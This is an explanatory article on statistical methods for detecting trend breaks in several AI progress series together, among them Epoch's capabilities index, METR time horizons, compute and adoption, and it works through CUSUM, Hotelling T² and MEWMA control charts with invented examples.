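# Detecting trend breaks in several AI progress series at once

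## The series, and what counts as a break in one

A trend break, or changepoint, is a date at which the process behind a series of measurements changes, usually in the level or slope of its trend. Methods for detecting breaks come from factory quality control and economics, but they also apply to AI progress, where a break would mean that AI has begun to improve or spread at a different pace. Researchers track many series at once: test scores, the length of task that AI systems can complete, the computing power behind them, and the money and use they attract. They test several series together because each one is short and noisy and has its own errors.

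According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores came from Anthropic's own version of a public index, so this is a single-series alarm, meaning a detection that rests on one series.

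### Four kinds of series

The public index is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates one score per model from the model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests). *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. The unit is arbitrary, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits all the scores together as new results come in, so an old model's score can change without anyone retesting the model.

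The frontier trend includes only models that set a record. Epoch AI lists thirteen of them among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The gaps between them range from 16 to 104 days. Their ECI scores rise roughly in a straight line, so they need no transformation. The rise is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without the reasoning step. A model that falls short of the standing record isn't added to the series, so a slowdown would first appear as a longer gap between records. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the latest record is 174 points, set by Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

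METR's own series is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR runs a model on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and records the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the data point. Each data point takes at least a week or two of work, and METR skips some models. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the gaps between additions ranged from one to 72 days. Time horizons grow exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm, which makes steady doubling a straight line. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

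The horizon's current level is harder to state than its growth rate. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still follow an exponential path. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A break in the horizon is thus a break in performance on a certain kind of work, mostly software tasks that a program can grade.

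Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. A release adds a data point if the developer discloses the figure or an outsider can estimate it. Growth is multiplicative, so the trend is again roughly straight on a log scale. A related series, the AI computing capacity added worldwide, has a point every quarter. Bogaart and colleagues report that these additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. Capacity is used to serve users as well as to train models, so it is only a loose proxy for training compute.

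Revenue and adoption measure what people do with AI. A revenue point is usually an annualized sales rate that companies or the press disclose at irregular dates. Revenue also suits a log scale. An adoption point is the share of people or firms using AI in one survey wave. A share cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, and analysts often straighten the curve with the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Two survey waves are enough to calculate a growth rate, but showing that the rate has changed takes at least three, and more if the survey is noisy.

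### Residuals, level shifts and slope changes

A residual is the gap between an observation and the trend line at the same date. The least-squares line through the thirteen ECI records is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. It rises 14.2 points a year, and the scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The line reaches 168 when extended to November 9, 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, so its residual is +6.

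That is about five times the usual scatter, but it isn't decisive, because the line is itself an estimate and becomes less certain the further it extends past the data. Single scores are uncertain too, with Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 spanning 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch also changed its scoring method between the two sets of figures, which moved scores by about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score "just one data point", which seems the right way to treat it.

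The line also has to stay fixed as new points are added. If an analyst refits it with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 included, the slope rises to 15.9 points a year and Fable's residual shrinks from 6 points to less than 4. Refitting moves the line towards the new points, which makes a break harder to detect.

What kind of change could produce a run of high residuals? Write the old trend as a + b·t, where t is time. After a break at date T it becomes

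a + b·t + λ + γ·(t − T).

Here λ is a level shift, a one-off jump, and γ is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of growth. Suppose the ECI has been rising 14 points a year. If it jumps 6 points once and then resumes that pace, it stays 6 points above the old line. If it makes no jump but doubles its pace to 28 points a year, it is about 6 points above the old line after five months and 14 points above it after a year. Soon after a break, an analyst can therefore have good evidence that something changed but almost none about which change it was, although only the slope change implies faster progress from then on.

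A trend's slope can rise or fall at a break, and two series may break in opposite directions within the same year. Growth in quarterly compute additions slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year around the start of 2024, while the ECI trend steepened in September 2024.

Measurement error can change the level of a series much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recomputed the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a log scale without changing its slope. Only an error that grows along the series can bend the line. ErnestScribbler suggests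 that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but had no data to test this.

The choice of scale can also create a change in slope. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, steady gains in ability would raise the log horizon quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly after it, so its slope would change without any change in the pace of improvement.

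### A chart for one series

The simplest tool for watching a single series is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up residuals, so that several modest ones in the same direction can count for as much as one large one. First divide each residual by the standard deviation to get z. Then keep a running total C:

new C = max(0, old C + z − k).

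The allowance k, often 0.5, makes ordinary noise drain away, and the total never goes below zero. The chart signals when C passes a threshold h. Here are five invented residuals, with k = 0.5 and h = 3:

| Observation | Residual z | z − k | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The chart signals at the fifth observation. No residual reaches 2, so a rule that required a single residual of at least two standard deviations would not have signaled. A second chart with the signs reversed detects falls.

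Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. If the process changed just before the third observation, the delay here is three observations. Noise alone will eventually push C past any threshold, and a threshold low enough to give a short delay makes these false alarms more frequent. The average run length is the expected number of observations before the chart signals. When there is no change, it is about 118 for the chart above, if the residuals are independent and normally distributed. The false-alarm rate, the chance of a false alarm per observation, is then roughly 1 in 118. When the mean has shifted up by one standard deviation, the same chart takes 6.4 observations on average to signal. Raising h to 4 increases the average run between false alarms to about 336 observations and the average delay to 8.3.

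The thirteen ECI records came 53 days apart on average. At that rate, 118 observations would take about 17 years and 6.4 observations about 11 months. An analyst who finds 11 months too long can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or find more data.

### Finished records and arriving data

A CUSUM is an online method, also called monitoring. The analyst updates it with every observation and decides each time whether to raise an alarm. In an offline test, the analyst checks a finished record once for a break anywhere in it. Casini and Perron (2018) review the offline methods in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. In the basic version, the analyst tries every admissible break date, fits a separate trend on each side, and keeps the date that leaves the smallest sum of squared residuals. The test then measures how much better this fit is than that of a single unbroken trend. Because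 the analyst has picked the best-fitting date out of many, the improvement must exceed a higher threshold than it would for a date fixed in advance.

Offline tests normally leave out dates close to either end of the record, where one side would have too few points to fit. A 15% margin on thirteen ECI records excludes about two at each end. Such a test is therefore weakest for the latest releases, which people most want to know about.

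An analyst cannot turn an offline test into a monitor by rerunning it at each release. If a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty on a finished record, every rerun adds another chance of error, and with enough reruns a false alarm becomes likely. Online methods use thresholds that account for this repetition, which is why they work with run lengths.

Ho and colleagues estimated the delay directly for the ECI approach by simulating capability data with a built-in acceleration. They reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. This is much quicker than the 11 months above, but the two cases differ. A doubled slope adds 14 points a year to the residuals from the old line, so they reach 3.5 points after three months, about three times the scatter of the real records, and keep growing. The simulation also had a single sharp breakpoint, and Ho and colleagues say that real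 accelerations might be more continuous. A gradual acceleration would take longer to detect.

### Two kinds of correlation

Adding other series provides more data without waiting. How much they help depends on how they correlate, and "correlation" can mean two things that are easy to confuse.

Almost any two series that rise over time correlate strongly. For example, the invented series 11, 16, 36, 36, 51 and 9, 22, 30, 38, 51 have a correlation of 0.96. A straight line fitted to either series rises by 10 a step. Subtracting that line leaves residuals of 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 in the first and −1, 2, 0, −2, 1 in the second. The correlation between the residuals is exactly zero, so the 0.96 came entirely from the shared upward trend.

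The ECI and the time horizon resemble each other in the same way. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. The index's growth of 14 points a year therefore corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost the same as METR's 131 days, though the two rates cover somewhat different periods. This agreement is reassuring about the trends but doesn't help determine whether both series have just broken from them.

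How much evidence a second series adds depends on residual correlation, which is the correlation between the series' deviations from trend. A CUSUM adds up these deviations, so if two series tend to deviate together for reasons unrelated to a break, a high residual in the second partly repeats the evidence from the first. This can easily happen with the capability series, because one unusually strong model can set a record on both the ECI and the time horizon in the same month and move both charts. A survey of how often people use AI is less exposed to this problem, though it has others.

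Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the previous trend line in one series. If time horizon, compute and adoption had all turned upward in the same quarter, how much stronger would the evidence of a trend break have been than with one series alone?

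## How much correlated series add to one another

Suppose an analyst follows the ECI, the time horizon, training compute and adoption, and tests each separately for an upward break. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the residuals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Residual correlation lowers this chance because false alarms then tend to coincide. With a correlation of 0.6 between every pair of series, the chance is about 13%, still far above the intended 5%.

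The usual correction for four tests is to run each at 1.25%, a quarter of the 5% level. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less but lowers power, the chance of detecting a real change. If a series shifts up by one standard deviation of its residuals, a one-sided test detects the shift 26% of the time at the 5% level, but only 11% of the time at 1.25%. If four independent series all shift by this much, at least one of the stricter tests detects a shift 36% of the time.

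Testing the sum of the four residuals raises the chance of detecting the break to 64%. A single residual of +1 falls short of the 1.645 that a one-sided 5% test requires, but four of them add up to 4, and their sum has a standard deviation of only 2, so the sum is two standard deviations above zero. This advantage of pooling depends heavily on the residuals being independent.

### Measuring a shift against joint noise

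For one series, the natural measure of how visible a shift is would be the shift squared divided by the variance of the residuals. Noncentrality extends this to several series:

noncentrality = δ'Σ⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the list of shifts, one per series, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of each series' residual variance and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, replaces dividing by the variance. In *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992) found that the average run length of several standard charts depends on the shifts and covariances only through the noncentrality. Two different breaks with the same noncentrality are therefore equally easy for those charts to detect.

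The formula becomes easy to follow if every series has a residual variance of 1 and every pair has the same correlation ρ, above zero. Such residuals behave as if each were the sum of a shared part with variance ρ, identical in all the series, and a part of its own with variance 1 − ρ. Now let all p series shift up by 1. Their average also shifts up by 1. Averaging divides the variance of the separate parts by p but leaves the shared part untouched, so the variance of the average is

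ρ + (1 − ρ)/p = (1 + (p − 1)ρ)/p.

The differences between the series don't change when all of them shift equally, so the average holds all the evidence. The noncentrality is 1 divided by the variance above:

p/(1 + (p − 1)ρ).

If every series has variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average cannot fall below ρ. When all the series shift equally, their combined noncentrality therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ times that of a single series. If ρ is 0.6, even a thousand series give less than 1.67 times the noncentrality of one.

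Shifts of unequal size need a second term. Vsevolozhskaya, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *DOT*, split the noncentrality in this way for a problem in genetics, where researchers combine correlated test results from neighbouring gene variants. If m is the mean of the shifts and S is the sum of their squared differences from m, then

noncentrality = p·m²/(1 + (p − 1)ρ) + S/(1 − ρ).

The term with m levels off as series are added, at m²/ρ. The term with S keeps growing for as long as new series differ from one another as much as the old ones did. If just one series shifts by 1, m is 1/p and S is (p − 1)/p, and the two terms add up to

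(1 + (p − 2)ρ)/((1 − ρ)(1 + (p − 1)ρ)).

### Four series with a correlation of 0.6

Here are the results for four series, with each shift equal to one standard deviation. The correlation of 0.6 is for illustration only.

| Shift | Noncentrality, ρ = 0 | Noncentrality, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One series up | 1 | 1.96 |
| Two series up | 2 | 2.86 |
| Three series up | 3 | 2.68 |
| All four up | 4 | 1.43 |
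| Two up, two down | 4 | 10 |

With independent residuals, each additional series that shifts adds 1. With strongly correlated residuals, a rise in all four series is harder to detect than an equal rise in one. Bubeliny (2010), in *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data*, showed this for sets of genes and called it unexpected. When ρ is above 0.5, a shift in one series is easier to detect than an equal shift in all of them, however many series there are. Unless the correlation is small, equal upward shifts are easiest to detect when about half the series move.

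This happens because the series share part of their noise. When ρ is 0.6, all four often rise together by chance, so a real joint rise looks much like an ordinary fluctuation. They seldom move apart by chance. If two go up and two go down, subtracting one pair's average from the other's cancels the shared noise. The difference between the pairs shifts by 2 and has a variance of only 0.4, so the squared shift divided by the variance is 2²/0.4 = 10.

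The same cancellation makes a rise in one series easier to detect. The other three series provide an estimate of the shared noise, and subtracting it reduces the variance of the remaining series from 1 to 0.51. Bubeliny gives a more extreme example, with two series and a correlation of 0.9. A shift of one standard deviation in one series alone is as detectable as a shift of 2.24 standard deviations in both, or opposite shifts of 0.51 standard deviations in each.

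This matters for AI progress because the break people most want to find, a general acceleration, would push the series in the same direction.

### The effective number of series

The formula p/(1 + (p − 1)ρ) also gives the effective number of series, which is the number of independent series that would provide the same evidence of a shared shift. Four series with a correlation of 0.6 provide as much evidence as 1.43 independent ones. The idea goes back at least to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) described the value of an additional correlated expert as "usually very little".

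For example, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the errors of professional economic forecasters in the United States from 1968 to 2023. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimated that the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. By the formula above, the survey's 40 or so forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth and 1.7 of inflation. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first five forecasters.

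Real correlations are rarely all equal, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the same formula still gives the variance of a plain average if the analyst replaces the variance with the average variance and ρ with the average covariance divided by the average variance. A plain average is the best weighted average when the correlations and variances are equal, but otherwise only in special cases.

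The effective number also helps in choosing which series to add. Suppose an analyst has four benchmark series with a correlation of 0.6. Adding any number of similar benchmarks can raise the noncentrality of a shared shift from 1.43 to at most 1.67. Adding a single adoption series with independent residuals would raise it to 2.43, if adoption also shifted by one standard deviation at the same time.

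Waiting for another observation can also help more than adding correlated series. If a shift lasts and successive residuals are independent, a second observation of the same series doubles its noncentrality from 1 to 2, compared with 1.43 from adding three correlated series. New ECI records have come often, so the wait for another is usually short.

### Directed and undirected tests

A directed test looks for one pattern of shifts chosen in advance. For a shared rise in series with equal variances and correlations, the best such test divides the average residual by its standard deviation and signals if the result exceeds 1.645. Its power at the one-sided 5% level depends on the square root of the noncentrality, which is how many standard deviations the average has moved:

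- one series: 26%
- four series with a correlation of 0.6: 33%
- four independent series: 64%

Adding more series with a correlation of 0.6, however many, would raise the power from 33% to at most 36%. For 64% power, the shift must be 2 standard deviations with one series, 1.67 with four correlated series and 1 with four independent series.

An analyst who treats the correlated series as independent would use too small a standard deviation for the average. The test would then signal more often because its false-alarm rate would rise to 16%, close to the 18.5% rate for four separate tests.

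An undirected test checks for a shift in any series, in either direction. The standard one uses Hotelling's T² statistic, which replaces the shifts in δ'Σ⁻¹δ with the observed deviations and can also serve as a chart. *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T²-test* (2019) states that this test is the most powerful among those whose result stays the same when the series are replaced with other combinations of them, such as sums and differences. Such a test cannot favour a shared rise over any other pattern, because replacing the series in this way can turn one pattern into another.

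That neutrality is expensive. With four series and known covariances, noise contributes to the statistic in four independent directions, so the threshold has to allow for all of them. The statistic must exceed 9.49 for a 5% test, compared with 3.84 for the same kind of test on one series. A shared rise adds evidence in only one direction, yet it has to clear the higher threshold. Here is the power of both tests when ρ is 0.6:

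| What happened | Directed test for a shared rise | Undirected test |
|---|---|---|
| All four up | 33% | 13% |
| One up | 9% | 17% |
| Two up, two down | 5% | 72% |

For a shared rise, the undirected test on four correlated series has half the power of a one-sided test on a single series, and less than the 17% power of the undirected test on one series. Even with independent residuals, the undirected test on four series reaches only 32% power, half the directed test's 64%. But the directed test almost never detects a break of the wrong shape. When two series rise and two fall, it signals a break only as often as it would by chance.

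Benchmark series can also diverge because a different developer takes the lead. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component, with positive weights on the benchmarks, accounts for about half the variance of scores across models. It also found a second, borderline-significant component that separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Claude models did relatively well on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. If this still holds, a change of record holder from OpenAI to Anthropic, like the one in November 2026, would raise scores on some benchmarks relative to others. An undirected test is good at detecting such a change, even when the overall pace of progress stays the same.

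A directed test can also look for a break in a single series. If the analyst is sure the other three series have not shifted, using them to subtract the shared noise gives a power of 40%, compared with 26% from the single series alone. In this example, correlated series are more useful as a baseline for comparison than as confirmation of a shared break. But if all four series have risen, the subtraction removes most of the rise and the power falls to 8%.

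All these figures assume that the analyst knows Σ. For four series, Σ contains four variances and six covariances, which are hard to estimate well from short records. Bubeliny simulated two series with a correlation of 0.9 and estimated the covariances from the same data. With five observations before the change and five after it, the scaled T² statistic averaged between 9 and 10, although the true noncentrality was 5.26. With twenty on each side, it averaged about 5.9. An analyst who treated the small-sample figure as the true one would overstate the evidence, so the threshold must be higher when the record is short. The directed test is less affected because it needs only the variance of the average.

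The further assumption of normality is doubtful for series with occasional large jumps. An analyst can replace the residuals with their ranks and lose fairly little efficiency. *Homogeneity and change-point detection tests for multivariate data using rank statistics* (2011) gives a rank-based test that, under the paper's conditions, is at least 86% as efficient as Hotelling's test in large samples.

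### Splitting one benchmark into two

A second benchmark adds little evidence of a shared trend break when its residuals are strongly correlated with those of the first. Suppose we randomly split one benchmark's questions into two halves, each with a residual variance of 1, and the halves have a residual correlation of 0.96. A shared shift of one standard deviation has a noncentrality of 1 with either half alone and 2/1.96, or 1.02, with both, so the second half adds 2%. An analyst who treated the halves as independent would report 2, and the false-alarm rate of a 5% test would be 12%.

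The split can even reduce the evidence. Suppose there is also a second benchmark whose residuals are independent of the first's. Before the split, averaging the two benchmarks gives a noncentrality of 2. After it, a plain average of the three scores gives 1.83, because the two halves, which are practically one measurement, now get two thirds of the weight. Weighting the halves properly would raise the noncentrality to 2.02.

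Some benchmark suites contain highly correlated pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their scores on six benchmarks, and two of these, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models (Sha and Zhao, 2026, *BenchScope*). Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found two close pairs among 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. When they merged each pair into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places in the ranking, because the original positions had depended partly on how often the suite tested the same skill.

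Near-copies cause another problem in tests that weight series by Σ⁻¹. If one half of the split benchmark shifts by half a standard deviation and the other doesn't move, the noncentrality is 3.2, about three times that of a shift of one standard deviation in both. A small change in how someone grades one half could therefore trigger an undirected test. In a directed test, if the analyst expects a shift of 1 in one half and 0.9 in the other, the best weights are positive for the first and negative for the second, so a rise in the second half counts as evidence against a shared break. Morrison and Schmittlein warned that the formula gives "bizarre results" when Σ is close to having no inverse. Merging near-copies before testing avoids the problem and loses almost nothing.

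### Which correlation to use

Published correlations between AI benchmarks measure something different from the ρ in these formulas. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. If ρ were 0.73, any number of benchmarks would count as at most 1.4 independent ones. But these correlations are calculated across models, and Epoch AI notes that a wide range of release dates raises them, so much of the 0.73 may come from the shared upward trend.

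The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH and MuSR across all the models on the leaderboard, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188.

An analyst can also remove too much. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general capability from nine other benchmarks and subtracted its effect, which lowered the average correlation from 0.487 to 0.250. If every pair of their 12 benchmarks were equally correlated, that would raise the effective number of independent benchmarks from 1.9 to 3.2. But in a break test, subtracting general capability would also subtract the break, because an acceleration in AI progress would appear mainly as a faster rise in general capability. The analyst should remove only the old trend over time and keep all deviations from it.

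The resulting residual series are short, so estimates of their correlations are imprecise. Suppose two of them share thirteen dates, the number of records in the ECI trend, and have a sample correlation of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.86. If every pair had a correlation at the lower end, four series would provide as much information as 3.3 independent ones. At the upper end, they would provide as much as 1.1.

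## Control charts for several series at once

A control chart for several series works like the CUSUM for a single series. At each new date, the analyst combines the latest residuals into a single number and compares it with a threshold. The three standard charts come from factory quality control and differ mainly in how they use residuals from earlier dates.

### Three charts on the same residuals

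Let x be the list of residuals at one date, each divided by its standard deviation. Hotelling's T² chart uses only this latest list:

T² = x'Σ⁻¹x.

For two series with a correlation of 0.6, this works out as

T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.2 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.8.

The sum of the two residuals has a variance of 3.2, and their difference has a variance of 0.8. Each term in T² is the square of the sum or the difference, divided by its variance. The square root of T² is how far the two series are from the trend, in joint standard deviations.

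The multivariate CUSUM, which R. B. Crosier introduced in 1988, keeps a running total for each series. If S is the list of totals, the analyst adds the new residuals and calculates the distance of the result:

C = √((S + x)'Σ⁻¹(S + x)).

If C is no greater than an allowance k, the analyst resets every total to zero. Otherwise the analyst multiplies every total by 1 − k/C, which shortens the distance by k and keeps the totals in the same proportions. The chart signals when the shortened distance exceeds a threshold h. Fricker (2007), in *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance*, notes that Crosier did not derive this rule from theory but found that it worked well in simulations.

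The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, of Lowry and colleagues keeps a weighted average Z of all the lists so far:

new Z = (1 − λ)·old Z + λ·x.

With λ = 0.1, the latest residuals have a weight of 10%, the ones before them 9%, and so on. Averaging reduces the noise, and after many dates the covariance matrix of Z approaches Σ·λ/(2 − λ), which is Σ/19 here. The chart signals when 19·Z'Σ⁻¹Z exceeds its threshold.

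Here are all three on seven invented pairs of residuals with a correlation of 0.6:

| Observation | Series 1 | Series 2 | T² (threshold 10.6) | CUSUM (5.5) | EWMA (8.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
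| 7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 11.0 |

Each threshold gives an average run length of about 200 observations when nothing has changed. The CUSUM setting, k = 0.5, comes from *The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data* (Wu, 2006), and the EWMA threshold comes from *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (Knoth, 2018).

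From the third observation on, both series are about 1.7 standard deviations above trend. T² stays below half its threshold because no single date is unusual enough. The CUSUM signals at the sixth observation. At the third observation, its totals are 1.9 and 1.2, at a distance of 1.9. Multiplying both totals by 1 − 0.5/1.9 reduces them to 1.4 and 0.9, at a distance of 1.4, and the CUSUM then adds the fourth pair of residuals.

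The EWMA signals at the seventh observation. Its averages are then only 0.69 and 0.67, but their noise variance is one-nineteenth that of single residuals. In a short record, the long-run covariance matrix makes the test too conservative, because Z starts at exactly zero and has had little time to vary. *A General Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Choi, Lee and Hawkins, 2002) gives the exact version, which multiplies the long-run matrix by 1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ after n observations. With that version and its slightly higher threshold of 8.79, the EWMA would also signal at the sixth observation.

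### How long the charts take

The average run length of these charts depends on the shift only through its noncentrality, which measures the length of the shift once the data are rescaled. In the example, dividing the sum and the difference by their standard deviations gives two uncorrelated quantities with the same variance, so the noise forms a round cloud when one is plotted against the other. The charts use only distances in this plot, so changing the direction of the shift but not its length doesn't affect the average run length. The same argument holds for any number of series, with other combinations in place of the sum and difference.

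Published tables usually list the square root of the noncentrality, which is the distance of the shift. For four series, with λ = 0.1 and a shift that is present from the first observation, the average run lengths are:

| Distance of the shift | T² | EWMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 138 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 61.0 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The EWMA figures and the T² figure at distance 1 come from Knoth. The other T² figures follow from the chi-square distribution, since the average run length is 1 divided by the chance that a single observation exceeds the threshold. T² detects shifts faster than EWMA only when they are very large.

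Adding series makes both charts slower to detect a shift if the noncentrality stays the same. At a noncentrality of 1, the T² chart takes 41.9 observations with two series and 92.5 with ten, while the EWMA chart takes 10.1 with two and 15.9 with ten.

Lowry and colleagues found that the multivariate CUSUM performs about as well as the EWMA. In Wu's simulations of two series, the CUSUM was somewhat slower to detect shifts. For three shifts of increasing size, it took an average of 33.5, 11.0 and 6.4 observations, while the EWMA took 28.7, 8.9 and 4.6.

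Charts with memory, unlike T², suffer from inertia, an extra delay in signaling a shift when earlier data have pulled the chart the other way. Suppose a lull has pulled the EWMA of two series almost to its threshold on the low side, and the series then shift upward by a distance of 1. Without noise, the EWMA would need 16 observations to signal the rise, compared with 11 if it had started from zero. Knoth found that even in the worst case, an EWMA with a well-chosen λ takes 15.4 observations with four series, a quarter of what T² needs. But inertia does the most harm when the shift is large and T² would signal almost at once, so Lowry and colleagues advise always running a T² chart alongside. *An Investigation of Combinations of Multivariate Shewhart and MEWMA Control Charts* (Reynolds and Stoumbos, 2008) studies such pairs.

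### A chart for acceleration only

All three charts are undirected, so a slowdown can trigger them as easily as a speed-up. If only a shared acceleration matters, the natural choice is a CUSUM that J. D. Healy published in 1987. The analyst chooses the expected shift δ in advance, calculates its distance D = √(δ'Σ⁻¹δ), and keeps one running total:

new H = max(0, old H + δ'Σ⁻¹x/D − D/2).

Each step adds 1/D times the logarithm of how much more probable the residuals are with the shift than without it. If the series are equally correlated and δ is the same for all of them, δ'Σ⁻¹x/D is the average residual divided by the standard deviation of that average, so Healy's chart is an ordinary single-series CUSUM of the average.

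With D = 1 and a threshold of 3.5, the average run length without a change is again about 200. On the seven pairs of residuals above, H reaches 4.3 at the fifth observation, so this chart signals first. For a shift of distance 1 in the chosen direction, the chart takes 7.4 observations on average to signal, regardless of the number of series.

Fricker warns that Healy's chart is less effective than Crosier's when the shift is close but not identical to the expected one. The four series with a correlation of 0.6 show how that can happen. The table gives average run lengths when some of them rise by one standard deviation. The EWMA values are interpolated from Knoth's figures.

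| Series that rise | Healy's CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5.7 | 10 |
| Three | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Two | 16 | 6.3 |
| One | 45 | 7.9 |

A rise in three of four series looks similar to a rise in all four, but Healy's chart does not use the evidence that the fourth has stayed behind. An analyst who uses the chart and expects an acceleration in AI to reach benchmarks, time horizons, compute and adoption together would detect it later if adoption lagged.

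One compromise is Fricker's change to Crosier's CUSUM, which stops any series' total from falling below zero. The chart then responds mainly to rises, without requiring their relative sizes to be specified in advance. In simulations of six equally correlated series, this one-sided version usually detected rises faster than the original. The exceptions were small rises in a few series when the correlation was high.

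Choi and colleagues changed the EWMA so that each series' average also uses the residuals of the other series. When four series rose by the same small amount, at a distance of 0.4, this change cut the average detection delay from about 60 observations to 45. They set both charts to average 300 observations between false alarms.

### Fifty years between false alarms

With one observation a quarter, an average run length of 200 is 50 years, far longer than any AI series has existed. False alarms can still come early. A T² chart with this average has a 10% chance of at least one within five years. If the average were 40 quarters, the chance would be 40%.

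The delays are a more serious problem. If all four series rise by one standard deviation, the EWMA takes about two and a half years to signal, and Healy's CUSUM takes nearly a year and a half. An analyst who can tolerate more false alarms could lower Healy's threshold from 3.5 to 2. The average time between false alarms would fall to about ten years, and the delay at distance 1 would fall from 7.4 quarters to 4.4.

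These run lengths assume a one-off level shift. If the ECI's growth rate doubled, its residual would keep growing, and with a reliable baseline any of these charts would signal within about three quarters. The charts with memory are worth the extra work for modest changes, where the delays are long.

### Twenty-one covariance terms from a dozen dates

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows Σ. For six series, Σ contains six variances and 15 covariances, and the analyst may have only a dozen dates from which to estimate these 21 values.

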